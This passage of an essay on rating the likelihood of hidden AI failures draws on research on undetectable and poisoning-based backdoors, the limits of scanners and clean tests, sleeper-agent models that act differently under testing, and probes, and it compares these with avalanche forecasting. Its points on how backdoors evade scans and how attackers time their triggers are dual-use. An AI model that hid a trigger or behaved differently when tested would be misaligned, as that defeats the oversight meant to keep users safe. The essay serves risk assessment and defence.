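A rater who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect gets a probability between the two estimates. If half of the backdoors are adapted, 550 backdoored models pass, 500 of them with adapted backdoors, and a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being backdoored. The scan has removed most of the clumsy attacks but none of the careful ones, so the backdoors that remain are probably more dangerous on average than those it caught.

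Scanning again with the same tool would help very little, because a scanner that failed to isolate a trigger once will probably fail again for the same reason. A second clean result would lower the figure in the first example to about 0.01% only if the two scans' misses were independent. A different scanner could help more if it tends to miss different backdoors.

In the first example, the scanner flags 900 backdoored models and 4,950 clean ones, so only about 15% of flagged models have a backdoor. But when Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also returns the suspected trigger, which an investigator can test on fresh prompts, whereas a clean result includes nothing comparable to test.

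All of these probabilities depend on the assumed starting probability of 1%. That figure is a guess because, as the persistence experiments suggested, nobody has a good base rate for hidden backdoors. A scan result adjusts the guess without measuring the actual rate. A notice that reported 0.1% without the starting figure would make an estimate based on a guess look like a measurement.

### Backdoors that no practical scan could find

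Even better scanners may miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

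Their first result covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. It relies on digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can produce and others can check but not forge. The company builds the classifier to change its decision when those small alterations to an application contain a valid signature. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find an application that the classifier would decide differently if it had no backdoor. The method works for any classifier, and even someone who has seen altered applications can't make a new one without the key.

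In the second result, the bank has all the weights and the training data, and it still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones, or the resulting model from a clean one.

The second result is much stronger but applies to far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple designs, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, and neither is a language model. Both results assume that the attacker controls the training and that the inspector has limited computing power. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a faint hidden pattern in noisy high-dimensional data. Researchers widely believe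 these problems are hard but haven't proved it. Khilar cites later work that extends undetectability to some image models, and other work on a class of deeper networks in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power would fail to detect a backdoor.

An outsider who slips bad examples into someone else's training data has less power than a company that does the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that such poisoning would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples. For such an attack to work, the training process has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for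 the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the training process, and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard.

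The proof requires the defender to have a set of inputs already known to be triggers, but while a backdoor lies dormant, only the attacker has one. Kaneko expects such examples to come from deliberate attempts to provoke failures or from investigations after an incident. The proof also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It may therefore help contain a poisoning attack after its first victims, but it offers little help with rating the model before then.

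The two proofs make it important to know who trained the model. If a trustworthy developer might have unknowingly used poisoned data, a clean scan is some evidence that the model has no backdoor, and better scanners could make that evidence stronger. If the developer might have planted a backdoor, or someone else might have tampered with the weights directly, there may be no scan that can rule one out.

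Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead of inspecting the model. The trainer would prove it had run the agreed procedure, using random numbers it had not chosen alone. Such proofs currently take considerably more computation than the training itself. Customers also usually pay for the developer's expertise as well as its computers, in which case there is no agreed procedure to verify.

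### What clean test results rule out

A customer of an online service can't scan the weights but can send prompts and check the answers. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher failure rate, the chance of finding no failures would be below 5%. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this bound.

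If the failure rate were at the 0.03% bound, a customer who sends 20,000 requests a month would still receive about six harmful answers a month. The backdoored model in the earlier invented example fails on one request in two million, so a tester would need about six million clean, carefully checked results to bring the bound down to the true rate.

A clean result on 10,000 prompts puts an upper bound on the payload's frequency only for inputs drawn in the same way as those prompts. If none of the prompts could have contained the trigger, the payload could still appear every time the trigger is present.

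*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to get more information out of each test. A prompt that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one if the tester tries it a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the share of harmful answers to a given prompt its elicitation probability. Two models could both pass every test even if one has several prompts with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other has none above 1 in a billion.

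Their method extrapolates from the worst prompts in a small test to the worst prompts in a much larger deployment. They convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, a result from the statistics of extreme events suggests that, for high scores, log *S*(*ψ*) is roughly a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

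(Here *a* is the slope of the line, not the trigger's success rate.) They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. With 1,000 test prompts, those ten are the top 1%, and the extended line predicts the score that one prompt in 100,000 would reach. They can also use such predictions to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. The calculation resembles the earlier likelihood formula, except that each prompt has its own probability.

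The researchers tested the method on model-generated requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. With two of Anthropic's Claude models and their corresponding base models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000. Across these tests, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt came within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% did. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

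An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten would be good enough for many danger scales, because their levels are often that far apart. Most of the effort goes into measuring the elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly used shortcuts, such as the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated only from the model's word-by-word probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to measure harmful answers directly with fewer samples. The researchers steer the model towards harmful behaviour so that rare answers become common enough to count, and then correct the count for the steering.

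Both methods are better suited to failures that can arise in ordinary use than to hidden triggers. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that ten scores may not capture the extreme tail. The attackers they simulated also didn't adjust their prompts in response to the model, as real attackers can. With a well-made backdoor, prompts without the trigger may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, with no sign that adding a phrase would raise the probability to almost one. Accidental failures may give more warning. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave bad advice when the conversation involved the sea, and a large enough sample of ordinary conversations would include some that did.

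A model's ability to recognise tests causes a similar gap between test results and later behaviour, and the sleeper-agent experiments are direct evidence that training can produce this gap. The deployment marker and the year 2024 both represented the difference between testing and real use, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues chose their versions of the two triggers.

Researchers planted the cue phrase in those experiments, so the results don't show how often models come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. But test prompts can differ from real ones in many ways that a model could learn to detect. They may be shorter and tidier, for example, or use invented names and empty databases. Testers can reduce these differences by using real requests. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release helps with this, though it can't reflect later changes.

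It may be easier to catch the failure as it happens. Matsuoka describes linear probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity while it is answering. In controlled sleeper-agent models, the probes scored above 99% at separating imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour, on the same kind of ranking measure that Khilar cites. Some worked even though the researchers had built them without using the trigger. The probes might not work on another family of models or against an attacker who trained the model to evade them. A developer could use such a probe to reduce the harm from a failure mode without knowing whether the model has one.

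### What a rater can estimate

Suppose a hospital wants a likelihood rating for a coding assistant that it can use only over the internet. The hospital can find *N* by counting its own monthly requests. It can also estimate how often the assistant fails on similar requests, using the zero-failure bound to work out how much testing it needs. If the hospital is worried only about ordinary mistakes, that may be enough for a rating with a stated period, reference class and margin of error.

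If someone has reported a particular trigger, the hospital can estimate *a* by adding the trigger to a few hundred of its usual requests, much as CrowdStrike did with political phrases. This doesn't require the weights. The hospital can estimate *t*, the share of requests that carry the trigger, by searching its logs. Past requests are a reasonable guide for an accidental trigger, such as the name of a payment library, but not for a backdoor, because an attacker can start sending the trigger at any time. For a backdoor, it would be better to ask who could place text in the assistant's input.

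For a trigger that nobody has found, the hospital can't estimate *t* or *a* separately. Its clean tests put an upper limit only on how often the combination occurs in requests like the ones it tested. Without the weights, it can't run even Microsoft's scanner, so it has no measurement to justify adjusting *h*. A rater with the weights could scan the model and reduce *h* somewhat for familiar kinds of backdoor, but would have to leave it almost unchanged for an attacker who knew about the scanner.

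The likelihood of harm from a failure mode can never exceed *h*, however often people use the model, so a rater would benefit greatly from a well-supported upper limit on *h*. Scans and prompts cannot provide that limit against a capable attacker. Evidence about how the developer made the model might provide it. This evidence includes where the training data came from, who could change the weights, and whether an outsider verified any of it. When it is missing, the accurate entry for the likelihood of an unknown trigger is "not estimated", which does not mean "low".

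## The avalanche forecast: rating a buried weak layer that can stay dormant for months

Avalanche forecasters can't measure the chance that a slope will release either, yet they publish a danger rating every day of the winter. In *Assessing and Communicating Likelihood and Probability of Snow Avalanches* (2024), Thumlert, Stefan and Langeland explain that forecasters' likelihood estimates are degrees of belief, because scientists don't fully understand how avalanches start and forecasters have too little data on the layers in the snow. The deep persistent slab is the closest thing in snow to a latent failure mode. It can stay dormant for weeks on a slope covered in ski tracks and then release as a very large avalanche.

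### How the slab forms and why it goes quiet

A slab avalanche needs a cohesive sheet of snow (the slab) on top of a weaker layer. Weak layers in fresh snow usually gain strength within days. Persistent weak layers stay weak much longer because their crystals bond badly. They often form in early winter, when a thin snowpack lies between warm ground and cold air. Water vapour rises through the snow and refreezes as angular, sugary grains called facets, or as larger, cup-shaped grains called depth hoar. Later storms bury the weak layer and build up the slab. According to the Colorado Avalanche Information Center's *Deep Persistent Slab*, this build-up takes weeks to months, and the problem can then last for weeks or months more.

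Rain can start the process too. In November 1996, rain soaked the snow from western Canada's Coast Ranges to the Rockies. Dry snow then covered the wet layer, arctic air froze it into a crust, and facets grew on the crust. *The crust that never dies* (Rettie, 2022) links that layer to seven of the year's 13 avalanche deaths.

According to Varsom, Norway's avalanche warning service, an avalanche releases when the load on the weak layer exceeds the layer's strength. In quiet weather the load stays roughly constant while the layer slowly gains strength, so the slab becomes harder to trigger. New or wind-blown snow adds load, and strong sun or a rapid temperature change can also make the layer sensitive again. The Colorado Avalanche Information Center's *Persistent Slab* describes such layers as cycling between reactive and nonreactive periods. Weather records fit this account. *Meteorological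 variables associated with deep slab avalanches on persistent weak layers* found that days with these avalanches tended to follow a week of heavier loading and 24 hours of warmer temperatures.

Forecasters call the quiet periods dormancy. In late January 2022, Rettie, a forecaster at Avalanche Canada, warned that a crust from the previous month had become hard to trigger but could still produce enormous avalanches. One had come down east of Revelstoke on 22 January and covered an avalanche shed, a roof that carries slides over a road.

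Ski tracks are poor evidence that such a slope is safe. Under a thick, hard slab, a skier's weight barely reaches the weak layer. Where the slab is thin, such as near rocks, the weight reaches the layer and can start a crack that runs beneath the thick part and releases the whole slope. Dozens of people may ski the thick part before someone crosses the thin spot. On 23 February 2026, according to the Utah Avalanche Center, the fifth skier on a slope triggered the slab.

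Suppose each skier has a 1 in 500 chance of crossing the trigger point. Thirty skiers would then cross a dangerous slope without setting off an avalanche 94% of the time. A forecaster who gave the slope a 50% chance of being dangerous beforehand should still give it more than 48% afterwards. Skiers also follow one another's lines, so 30 tracks may test only a few places. The 100,000 clean test prompts in the coding example were weak evidence for similar reasons.

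### The conceptual model of avalanche hazard

*A Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard*, published by Statham, Haegeli and colleagues in *Natural Hazards* in 2018, sets out step by step a judgement that forecasters had often made by intuition. Tremper, a former director of the Utah Avalanche Center who helped to write the model, reported that year in *Applications of Risk Matrices for Avalanche Forecasting and Education* that forecasters across North America had widely adopted it.

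A forecaster who uses it answers four questions in order:

1. What type of avalanche problem exists?
2. Where in the terrain is it?
3. How likely is an avalanche?
4. How big would it be?

If there are several problems on the same day, the forecaster goes through the questions separately for each.

Forecasters identify the type first because the rest of the forecast, including the advice, depends on it. A storm slab, which forms in new snow, usually settles within days, so a skier can wait, but a deep persistent slab may need to be avoided for a season. Forecasters answer the second question by listing elevations and the compass directions that slopes face, sometimes adding features such as shallow, rocky ground.

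To judge likelihood, the forecaster combines two simpler judgements. Sensitivity to triggers describes how much of a push the slab needs, from "unreactive" to "touchy". Spatial distribution describes how densely the problem occurs in the terrain and how easily a forecaster can find evidence of it. Thumlert and colleagues reproduce the table that combines them:

| Sensitivity to triggers | Isolated | Specific | Widespread |
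|---|---|---|---|
| Unreactive | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Stubborn | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Reactive | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| Touchy | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |

A deep persistent slab that is stubborn and confined to specific places is therefore rated "possible". The table gives no percentages for its words.

Size has firmer definitions, based on what an avalanche could destroy. Size 1 is relatively harmless to people, while size 2 could bury, injure or kill a person. Size 3 could destroy a car or a small wooden house, and size 4 a railway carriage or several buildings. Size 5, the largest known, could destroy a village. Typical mass rises about tenfold with each size. Forecasters use half sizes for avalanches that fall in between, such as the one near Revelstoke, which was a 4.5.

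The forecaster then draws each problem as a rectangle on a chart, with likelihood on the vertical axis and size on the horizontal. The rectangle's height covers the range of plausible likelihoods and its width covers the range of plausible sizes, so a forecaster who is unsure draws a bigger rectangle. Hazard increases towards the upper right.

Statham and colleagues give the example of a day with two problems, a storm slab that is more likely to release and a persistent slab that would produce a larger avalanche. They rank the persistent slab as the greater hazard. The forecaster has to judge how much extra size makes up for a lower likelihood, since multiplying the two doesn't produce this ranking. The right trade-off isn't obvious, because a typical size 4 avalanche has about a hundred times the mass of a size 2, but a size 2 can already kill a skier. A larger avalanche is mainly harder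 for a skier to escape and survive, while in a village the extra size could determine whether any houses remain standing.

Tremper thinks the chart solves an old problem in avalanche education. Persistent slabs cause most avalanche deaths, but teachers have always struggled to explain in words why people should worry about something so hard to trigger. He finds this much easier to show with a picture, but this is an experienced teacher's opinion, and he does not report testing it on readers.

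The rectangles are ambiguous because, according to Tremper, their size and shape can show either uncertainty or variability. A tall rectangle could mean that the forecaster doesn't know how easily the slab will release, or that it releases easily on some slopes and hardly at all on others. Digging more snow pits might shrink the rectangle in the first case but not in the second. An estimated failure rate of 1% to 50% for an AI model would be ambiguous in the same way. The tester may have run too few tests, or the trigger may work much better in some kinds of request than in others.

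### From the chart to the public bulletin

Most of the public starts with the forecast's overall danger level. North American forecasters use five levels: low, moderate, considerable, high and extreme. The conceptual model has no formula for turning a hazard chart into one of these levels, so two forecasters could draw the same rectangles on the chart and still choose different levels. Clark (2019) studied the link between the model and the danger scale.

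An avalanche bulletin gives the danger level first, then adds detail. On 16 February 2026, *Forecast for the Salt Lake Area Mountains* (Gagne, 2026) rated the danger moderate on middle and upper slopes facing west, north and east. The same sentence included a warning that people could trigger an avalanche up to 2 feet deep and more than 100 feet wide on a buried persistent weak layer. Slopes loaded by wind from the south or southwest were the most likely to release. A hurried reader would get the danger level, location, avalanche type and size from the first few lines.

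The next tier normally covers each avalanche problem separately, with its location, likelihood and size, and travel advice. Below that, forecasters discuss their evidence and doubts. Utah has shown the type, likelihood and size of each problem graphically since 2005, according to Tremper.

Readers need the lower tiers because the same danger level can call for opposite behaviour. If "moderate" refers to small slabs that release easily, a skier can test a short slope with a safe run-out and learn from the result. If it refers to a deep persistent slab, that test is useless, because the slope may hold today and release under the next person. The Colorado Avalanche Information Center considers avoiding suspect areas, possibly for the rest of the season, the only really effective way to manage deep persistent slabs.

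Gagne's bulletin also separated the present danger from the expected change. It paired the moderate rating with an avalanche watch, because heavy snow and strong wind were due from that evening. Nine days later, the Utah Avalanche Center was warning of high danger across northern Utah. The moderate rating was accurate for the 16th, but a reader who saw only that rating would not have known how quickly it could go out of date.

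### Putting percentages on "unlikely"

Thumlert and colleagues want forecasters to say what their likelihood words mean in numbers. They first object to the 2018 model's definition of likelihood as the chance of an avalanche within a given place and period. That chance grows with the size of the place, so the same word can stand for very different numbers. Statham and colleagues themselves noted that a probability of 1% might count as "likely" on a single slope, while 10% might count as "unlikely" across a whole region.

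They propose instead defining likelihood as the average chance that an avalanche will release during the forecast period in a start zone with the problem. A start zone is the part of a slope where avalanches begin. The proposed percentages are below, with the number of avalanches they would imply for 50 start zones.

| Term | Chance for each start zone | Average number of avalanches from 50 |
|---|---|---|
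| Very likely | over 75% | over 37.5 |
| Likely | 50–75% | 25–37.5 |
| Fair chance | 5–50% | 2.5–25 |
| Unlikely | 0.1–5% | 0.05–2.5 |
| Highly unlikely | under 0.1% | under 0.05 |

A sixth term, "excluded", is for a chance of about one in a million.

One of their worked cases is a deep persistent slab in a region with about 1,000 start zones. The slab exists only in 50 of them, where the snow is thin. It is stubborn and confined to specific places, which their revised table classes as "unlikely". At 0.1% to 5% for each of 50 start zones, the region should expect between 0.05 and 2.5 avalanches. (The paper's text slips and applies the percentages to 100 paths, which would give 0.1 to 5, but its answer of "none and 3" fits 50.)

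An avalanche can be likely somewhere even when a release is unlikely on each slope. If the 50 start zones released independently, the chance of at least one avalanche would be about 5% at the bottom of the range and 92% at the top. The same effect produced the gap between one customer's monthly risk and the risk across ten million requests. Start zones aren't independent, though, because one storm loads many of them together. For the same average number of avalanches per day, that would mean more days with none and more days with several.

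The 2018 table classes this same stubborn, specific slab as "possible". Thumlert and colleagues list "possible" as another name for "fair chance", which they define as 5% to 50%. Someone who learned the new percentages and then read an old-style bulletin would therefore put the chance for each start zone at 5% or more, when the new table gives 5% or less for the same snow.

Thumlert and colleagues call their numbers a first suggestion and suspect that they are too high. They cite an analysis by Hafner and colleagues (2021) of two extreme avalanche situations near Davos, Switzerland, in which avalanches released from only 13% of the potential release area. That figure isn't directly comparable to theirs because it measures area, whereas under the new definition a start zone counts as released even if only a quarter of it slides. It also includes terrain where a particular avalanche problem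 may not have existed. But if so little of the terrain releases even in extreme situations, forecasters may seldom have reason to use "very likely" with its new meaning.

Lowering the percentages would create a different problem, since most people take "likely" to mean more than 50%. Thumlert and colleagues chose ranges close to ordinary usage, knowing that they might not match how often avalanches release. This choice would be harder for a scale of AI failures. The invented trigger in the coding model appeared in one request per million, so almost any accurate rating per request would be "highly unlikely", even when the failure mode, if present, was nearly certain to harm some user.

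One suggestion for a single slope is to use a different reference class, namely days with the same snow and weather. A 1% chance of release then means that the slope would release on one such day in a hundred. The same approach could help with a single AI model. The rater would estimate how many out of a hundred models with the same history and evidence would have the failure mode. This would still be a judgement, but the rater would have to say what counts as a similar model.

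Forecasters also have to state what trigger they are assuming. On a slope with a buried weak layer in settled weather, an avalanche that starts by itself may be unlikely while one triggered by a skier is likely. Thumlert and colleagues point out that the second likelihood is conditional, because the forecaster assumes that someone skis the slope. A rating for an AI model likewise needs to separate *t*, how often the trigger appears, from *a*, how often the payload follows when it does.

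Warnings also make the forecasts harder to check. If people avoid a slope because its rating is high and no avalanche follows, nobody knows whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked. Blocking a suspected trigger in an AI product would similarly make it hard to tell whether the trigger would have caused a failure.

### When forecasters lower the danger

Lowering the rating may be the hardest part, because the weak layer is usually still there. In an article by the Utah forecaster Hardesty (2023), the Colorado forecaster Jason Konigsberg describes how he and his colleagues counted the days between the last loading of a persistent weak layer and each avalanche on it. They found very few avalanches after seven days without new loading, and even fewer after ten.

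Konigsberg insists that they never meant seven days to be a rule on its own. Avalanche counts would also fall with time simply because long dry spells are rarer than short ones, so a forecaster would want the rate per day as well. Konigsberg proposes using the measure alongside the usual field signs, which Hardesty lists as cracking, collapsing (a sudden settling of the snow underfoot), recent avalanches and a poor structure of snow layers.

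Forecasters can return the danger rating to "low" while a persistent weak layer is still in the snowpack, and Konigsberg has seen this happen many times in Colorado. "Low" means generally safe conditions, and he says a forecasting centre must have high confidence before it lowers the rating that far. Many AI benchmarks, by contrast, don't report confidence at all.

A week in Utah in January 2026 shows how forecasters reach that point. *Week in Review for Friday, January 9th* (Torrey, 2026) describes a storm cycle whose last snow fell the night before the 9th. By the 10th, the weak layer near the ground seemed unreactive and was gaining strength on middle-elevation slopes. On the 11th, however, forecasters heard of an avalanche in high, rocky terrain with thin snow cover that struck them as anomalous. On the 12th, they received late reports that a ski area's control team had set off large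 avalanches on the 10th. These had broken at the ground on steep, rocky upper slopes, the kind that already worried the forecasters most.

The forecasters removed the middle elevations from the problem's mapped area and began discussing whether to call the layer dormant. On the 15th, after a long discussion, they agreed to move to low danger, six days after the last snowfall rather than a full week. The late reports probably swayed them less than they might have, because the avalanches had happened where the forecasters already expected the remaining danger.

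Six weeks later the forecasters were more cautious about another layer, made of facets from January's dry spell. It probably began forming on the surface in the same fine weather that had allowed them to lower the danger. *Week in Review for Friday, February 27th* (Hardesty, 2026) calls this layer increasingly dormant. The last known avalanche on it was on 26 February, but the danger stayed at considerable for much of the following week. A storm added about a foot of dense snow on Monday night, and the likelihood of triggering the slab had dropped by Wednesday. In January the forecasters had moved to low only five days after the control team's avalanches. The new load is a plausible reason for the difference, since days without an avalanche matter less if the load has just increased.

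Field tests don't always settle whether a weak layer is dormant. In his 2023 article, Hardesty describes standing at the top of a slope after a week without a reported avalanche on the layer. He has tapped on an isolated column of snow and sawed into the weak layer to see whether a crack would spread, and the results are encouraging. He is ready to call the layer dormant, but he has second thoughts and goes back to the ridge.

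### How well the comparison holds for AI models

The comparison works best for a failure mode that someone has already found. Forecasters often know that a weak layer exists because they watched it form and can dig down to it. In the likelihood formula, *h*, the chance that the problem is present at all, is then close to one, and the uncertainty is mostly about what would set it off. Testers can similarly retry mentions of Tibet with DeepSeek-R1 or the Latin trigger in Gaperon, and map the conditions under which each works. For a backdoor that nobody has found, *h* is the main unknown, and the conceptual model offers little help in estimating it. A forecaster can call a problem "isolated" when evidence of it is hard to find, but doing so assumes the problem exists somewhere.

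Dormancy is also more reassuring in snow than in a language model, because a dormant weak layer has become harder to trigger, which lowers *a*. A skier who would have released the slab a month ago may now cross it safely. A dormant backdoor may be as easy to trigger as on the day the model was released, and may have stayed dormant only because *t* has been zero so far.

Konigsberg's seven days therefore have no counterpart for an AI model. Weak layers tend to gain strength with time, and the snow melts in the end. A model's weights don't heal by themselves. They stay the same until someone changes them, and in the persistence experiments ordinary further training often weakened a trigger only slowly. A company can end the season for an online model by withdrawing it, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. (A false note in an assistant's memory comes closer to snow, because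 the product could delete old notes after a set time.)

Forecasters also learn from past avalanches. A large slide leaves debris and a visible scar, so somebody usually reports it, even if the report comes two days later. Thumlert and colleagues had a 20-year record of avalanches around Davos. The clinic's unsafe database query leaves no such visible evidence, and a rater has no comparable record of learned backdoors in AI products.

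A backdoor in a language model is in some ways easier to test than a weak layer in snow, if the tester knows the trigger. A snow pit destroys the snow it tests, and the slab may be much thinner a few metres away. Copies of a model are identical, so the tester can try the trigger thousands of times, and the result applies to other copies that run with the same settings. This advantage disappears when the trigger is unknown. A skier who crosses a slope puts some weight on it, but a prompt without the trigger may not test the backdoor at all.

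The most serious difference from avalanches is that an attacker can choose when a hidden AI failure occurs, holding back the trigger until a valuable target is using the model. The attacker can also read the rating rules. If raters announced that they would lower the danger level after six months without an incident, the attacker would know how long to wait. Accidental failures are more like avalanches in this respect, because nobody chooses when they happen.

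Some of the avalanche advice could apply even to a hidden backdoor, because it doesn't require knowing the exact trigger point. Rettie told skiers to stay out of avalanche terrain when the weather changed and to remain cautious for a few days afterwards. A rater could likewise list the changes that should prompt a new assessment of a coding assistant. If the product starts adding the date to every prompt or reading documents from outsiders, a trigger has a new way to reach the model. If it starts running code without approval, any payload could do more harm.

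Rettie also advised people to avoid large start zones and the paths below them, down to the valley bottom. The clinic could similarly keep the assistant away from patient records, which would limit the damage from a payload that nobody has identified. Avoidance is harder for a business, though, because a skier can usually find a gentler slope nearby, while a clinic that has built its software around one model may need months to replace it.

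## Tests of whether readers understand danger levels and likelihood words

European avalanche services have used a five-level danger scale since 1993, and North American services began using theirs a year later. For most of that time, hardly anyone checked what readers thought the levels meant. Recent surveys suggest that most people know the order of the levels but misjudge how much the danger differs between them. People also disagree widely about what words like "likely" mean, and so do the forecasters who use them.

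### Equal steps or growing steps

Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023), in *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, analysed an online survey of 3,195 backcountry users in Canada and the United States. Slightly more than two thirds of those asked could name all five danger levels in order. Participants also used two sliders to mark the mildest and most severe conditions each level could mean, on a scale from 0 (no avalanche hazard) to 100 (widespread large avalanches reaching the valley floor). The researchers then grouped 2,684 usable answers by the shape of the line through the midpoints of these ranges.

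About 65% of participants saw the scale as linear, with each level adding roughly the same amount of danger. Another 28% thought the steps got smaller towards the top, and only 7% thought they got larger. (The two groups that the researchers label linear add up to 61.3%. The 65% appears to include a small group whose line flattened slightly.)

The 7% were closest to the scientific view. At higher levels, avalanches are easier to trigger, can be triggered in more places and are larger, so the danger grows much faster than the level number. Morgan and colleagues cite studies that estimate that severity increases two- to fourfold with each level. The table shows how much these readings differ if "low" counts as 1.

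| Danger level | Equal steps | Doubling | Quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Considerable | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| High | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Extreme | 5 | 16 | 256 |

Readers who assume that danger rises in equal steps can see a middle level as too mild or too severe, depending on which level they compare it with. Someone who starts from "low" would think "high" is four times as bad, when it is 8 to 64 times as bad. Someone who starts from "extreme" and sets it at 100 would put "considerable" at 60, when it should be 25 if danger doubles with each level, or about 6 if it quadruples.

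People with training or experience were no more accurate. Morgan and colleagues suspect that the usual display is part of the cause, because it shows the levels as equal blocks of colour with numbers that rise by one. Readers could make the same mistake with Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, where each level is also a multiple of the one below.

The mistake had no obvious effect on what people said they would do. About 62% reported staying home at both "high" and "extreme", and people's views of the scale's shape did not predict their answers. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to the advice printed beside each level than to how severe they think it is. But people who stay home above a certain level only need to know the order of the levels. A hospital deciding whether a "high" rating justifies months of work to replace a model would also need to know how much worse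 "high" is than "moderate".

Morgan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with less encouraging results for written explanations. In 2009 the polling firm Ipsos Reid showed backcountry users new definitions of the danger levels. When people saw the new definition of "considerable" without the word itself, they chose safer terrain than they had with the old definition. When the familiar word appeared beside the new definition, they went back to their original choices. Designers of layered notices should therefore test the layers together, since a familiar word at the top can cancel the effect of a careful explanation below it.

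### What chance readers attach to a level

Morgan's participants rated overall severity, which has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether 60 was too high. Ebert, Miller and colleagues asked about probability instead in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*. In spring 2021 they asked 320 users of Scotland's avalanche forecasts to imagine someone crossing a large, steep snow slope and to estimate the chance of triggering an avalanche at each danger level. They also asked 19 of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters the same question.

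| Danger level | Users' average | Forecasters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Moderate | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| Considerable | 46.1% | 41.5% |
| High | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| Very high | 83.9% | 81.8% |

Both groups' estimates appear far too high. Ebert and colleagues cite a rough calculation by Jamieson and colleagues that puts the chance at no more than about 1% under "considerable" and 10% under "high". The users' average estimate was therefore at least 46 times the calculated chance for "considerable" and more than six times the calculated chance for "high".

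Both groups also underestimated how much the chance grows between levels. Users thought it roughly doubled from "moderate" to "considerable" and rose by only about 40% from "considerable" to "high". Jamieson's calculation implies a tenfold increase with each level. A Swiss study based on GPS tracks and accident records found that skiers' risk rose about fourfold at each of the first two steps. Only about one in ten users and four of the 19 forecasters gave answers in which each increase was larger than the one before.

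The survey accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so participants could not accurately report a chance as small as 0.1%. But this can't explain why the typical answer for "considerable" was close to 50. The true values are also uncertain, so the exact size of the overestimate matters less than its direction.

The form of the question made some difference. One group of users gave the percentage chance of an avalanche, a second estimated how many of 100 similar slopes would avalanche, and a third estimated how many times an avalanche would happen in 100 days. The two groups that estimated frequencies gave lower figures for "low" danger than the percentage group. The difference was weaker for "moderate" and undetectable at the higher levels.

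### What "likely" means to different people

Ebert and colleagues also asked what chance people had in mind when a forecast described triggering as "possible", "likely" or "very likely". Users' average answers were about 35%, 59% and 79%, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. When asked for a number of slopes out of 100, 54% of users put "likely" at 50 or less, compared with 18% when asked for a percentage.

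The forecasters, who gave their answers only as a number of slopes out of 100, disagreed nearly as much as the users. Their figures ranged from 2 to 50 for "possible", from 8 to 64 for "likely" and from 28 to 90 for "very likely". One forecaster's "very likely" (28) was well below another's "possible" (50). Ebert et al. warn of an "illusion of communication", in which colleagues agree on a word without noticing that they mean different things by it.

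Thumlert and colleagues report that a 2022 survey of avalanche professionals by Thumlert, Jamieson and Statham also found a "startling wide range" of probabilities for the standard likelihood words. According to PowderGuide's *World of science review ISSW2018 hazard communication and perception*, an earlier survey by Tart found that people agreed on what "certain" means but were much less clear about how "likely" differs from "very likely".

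More than half of the Scottish forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, although the word ordinarily means more than 50%. Ebert and colleagues suggest that forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high, because avalanches are rare on any one slope and can kill. Similarly, an AI engineer used to failure rates of one in a million might call one in a thousand "likely", and a buyer would take that to mean more often than not.

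Thumlert and colleagues recommend frequency statements, such as "5 out of 100 start zones", because the writer then has to say what the probability refers to. But in Ebert and colleagues' Scottish survey, readers' interpretations of "likely" and "very likely" varied more when they answered in frequencies than in percentages. This doesn't refute the recommendation, because the survey tested how readers turn an undefined word into a frequency, not whether they understand a frequency that a forecaster has supplied.

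### Official definitions, and numbers beside the words

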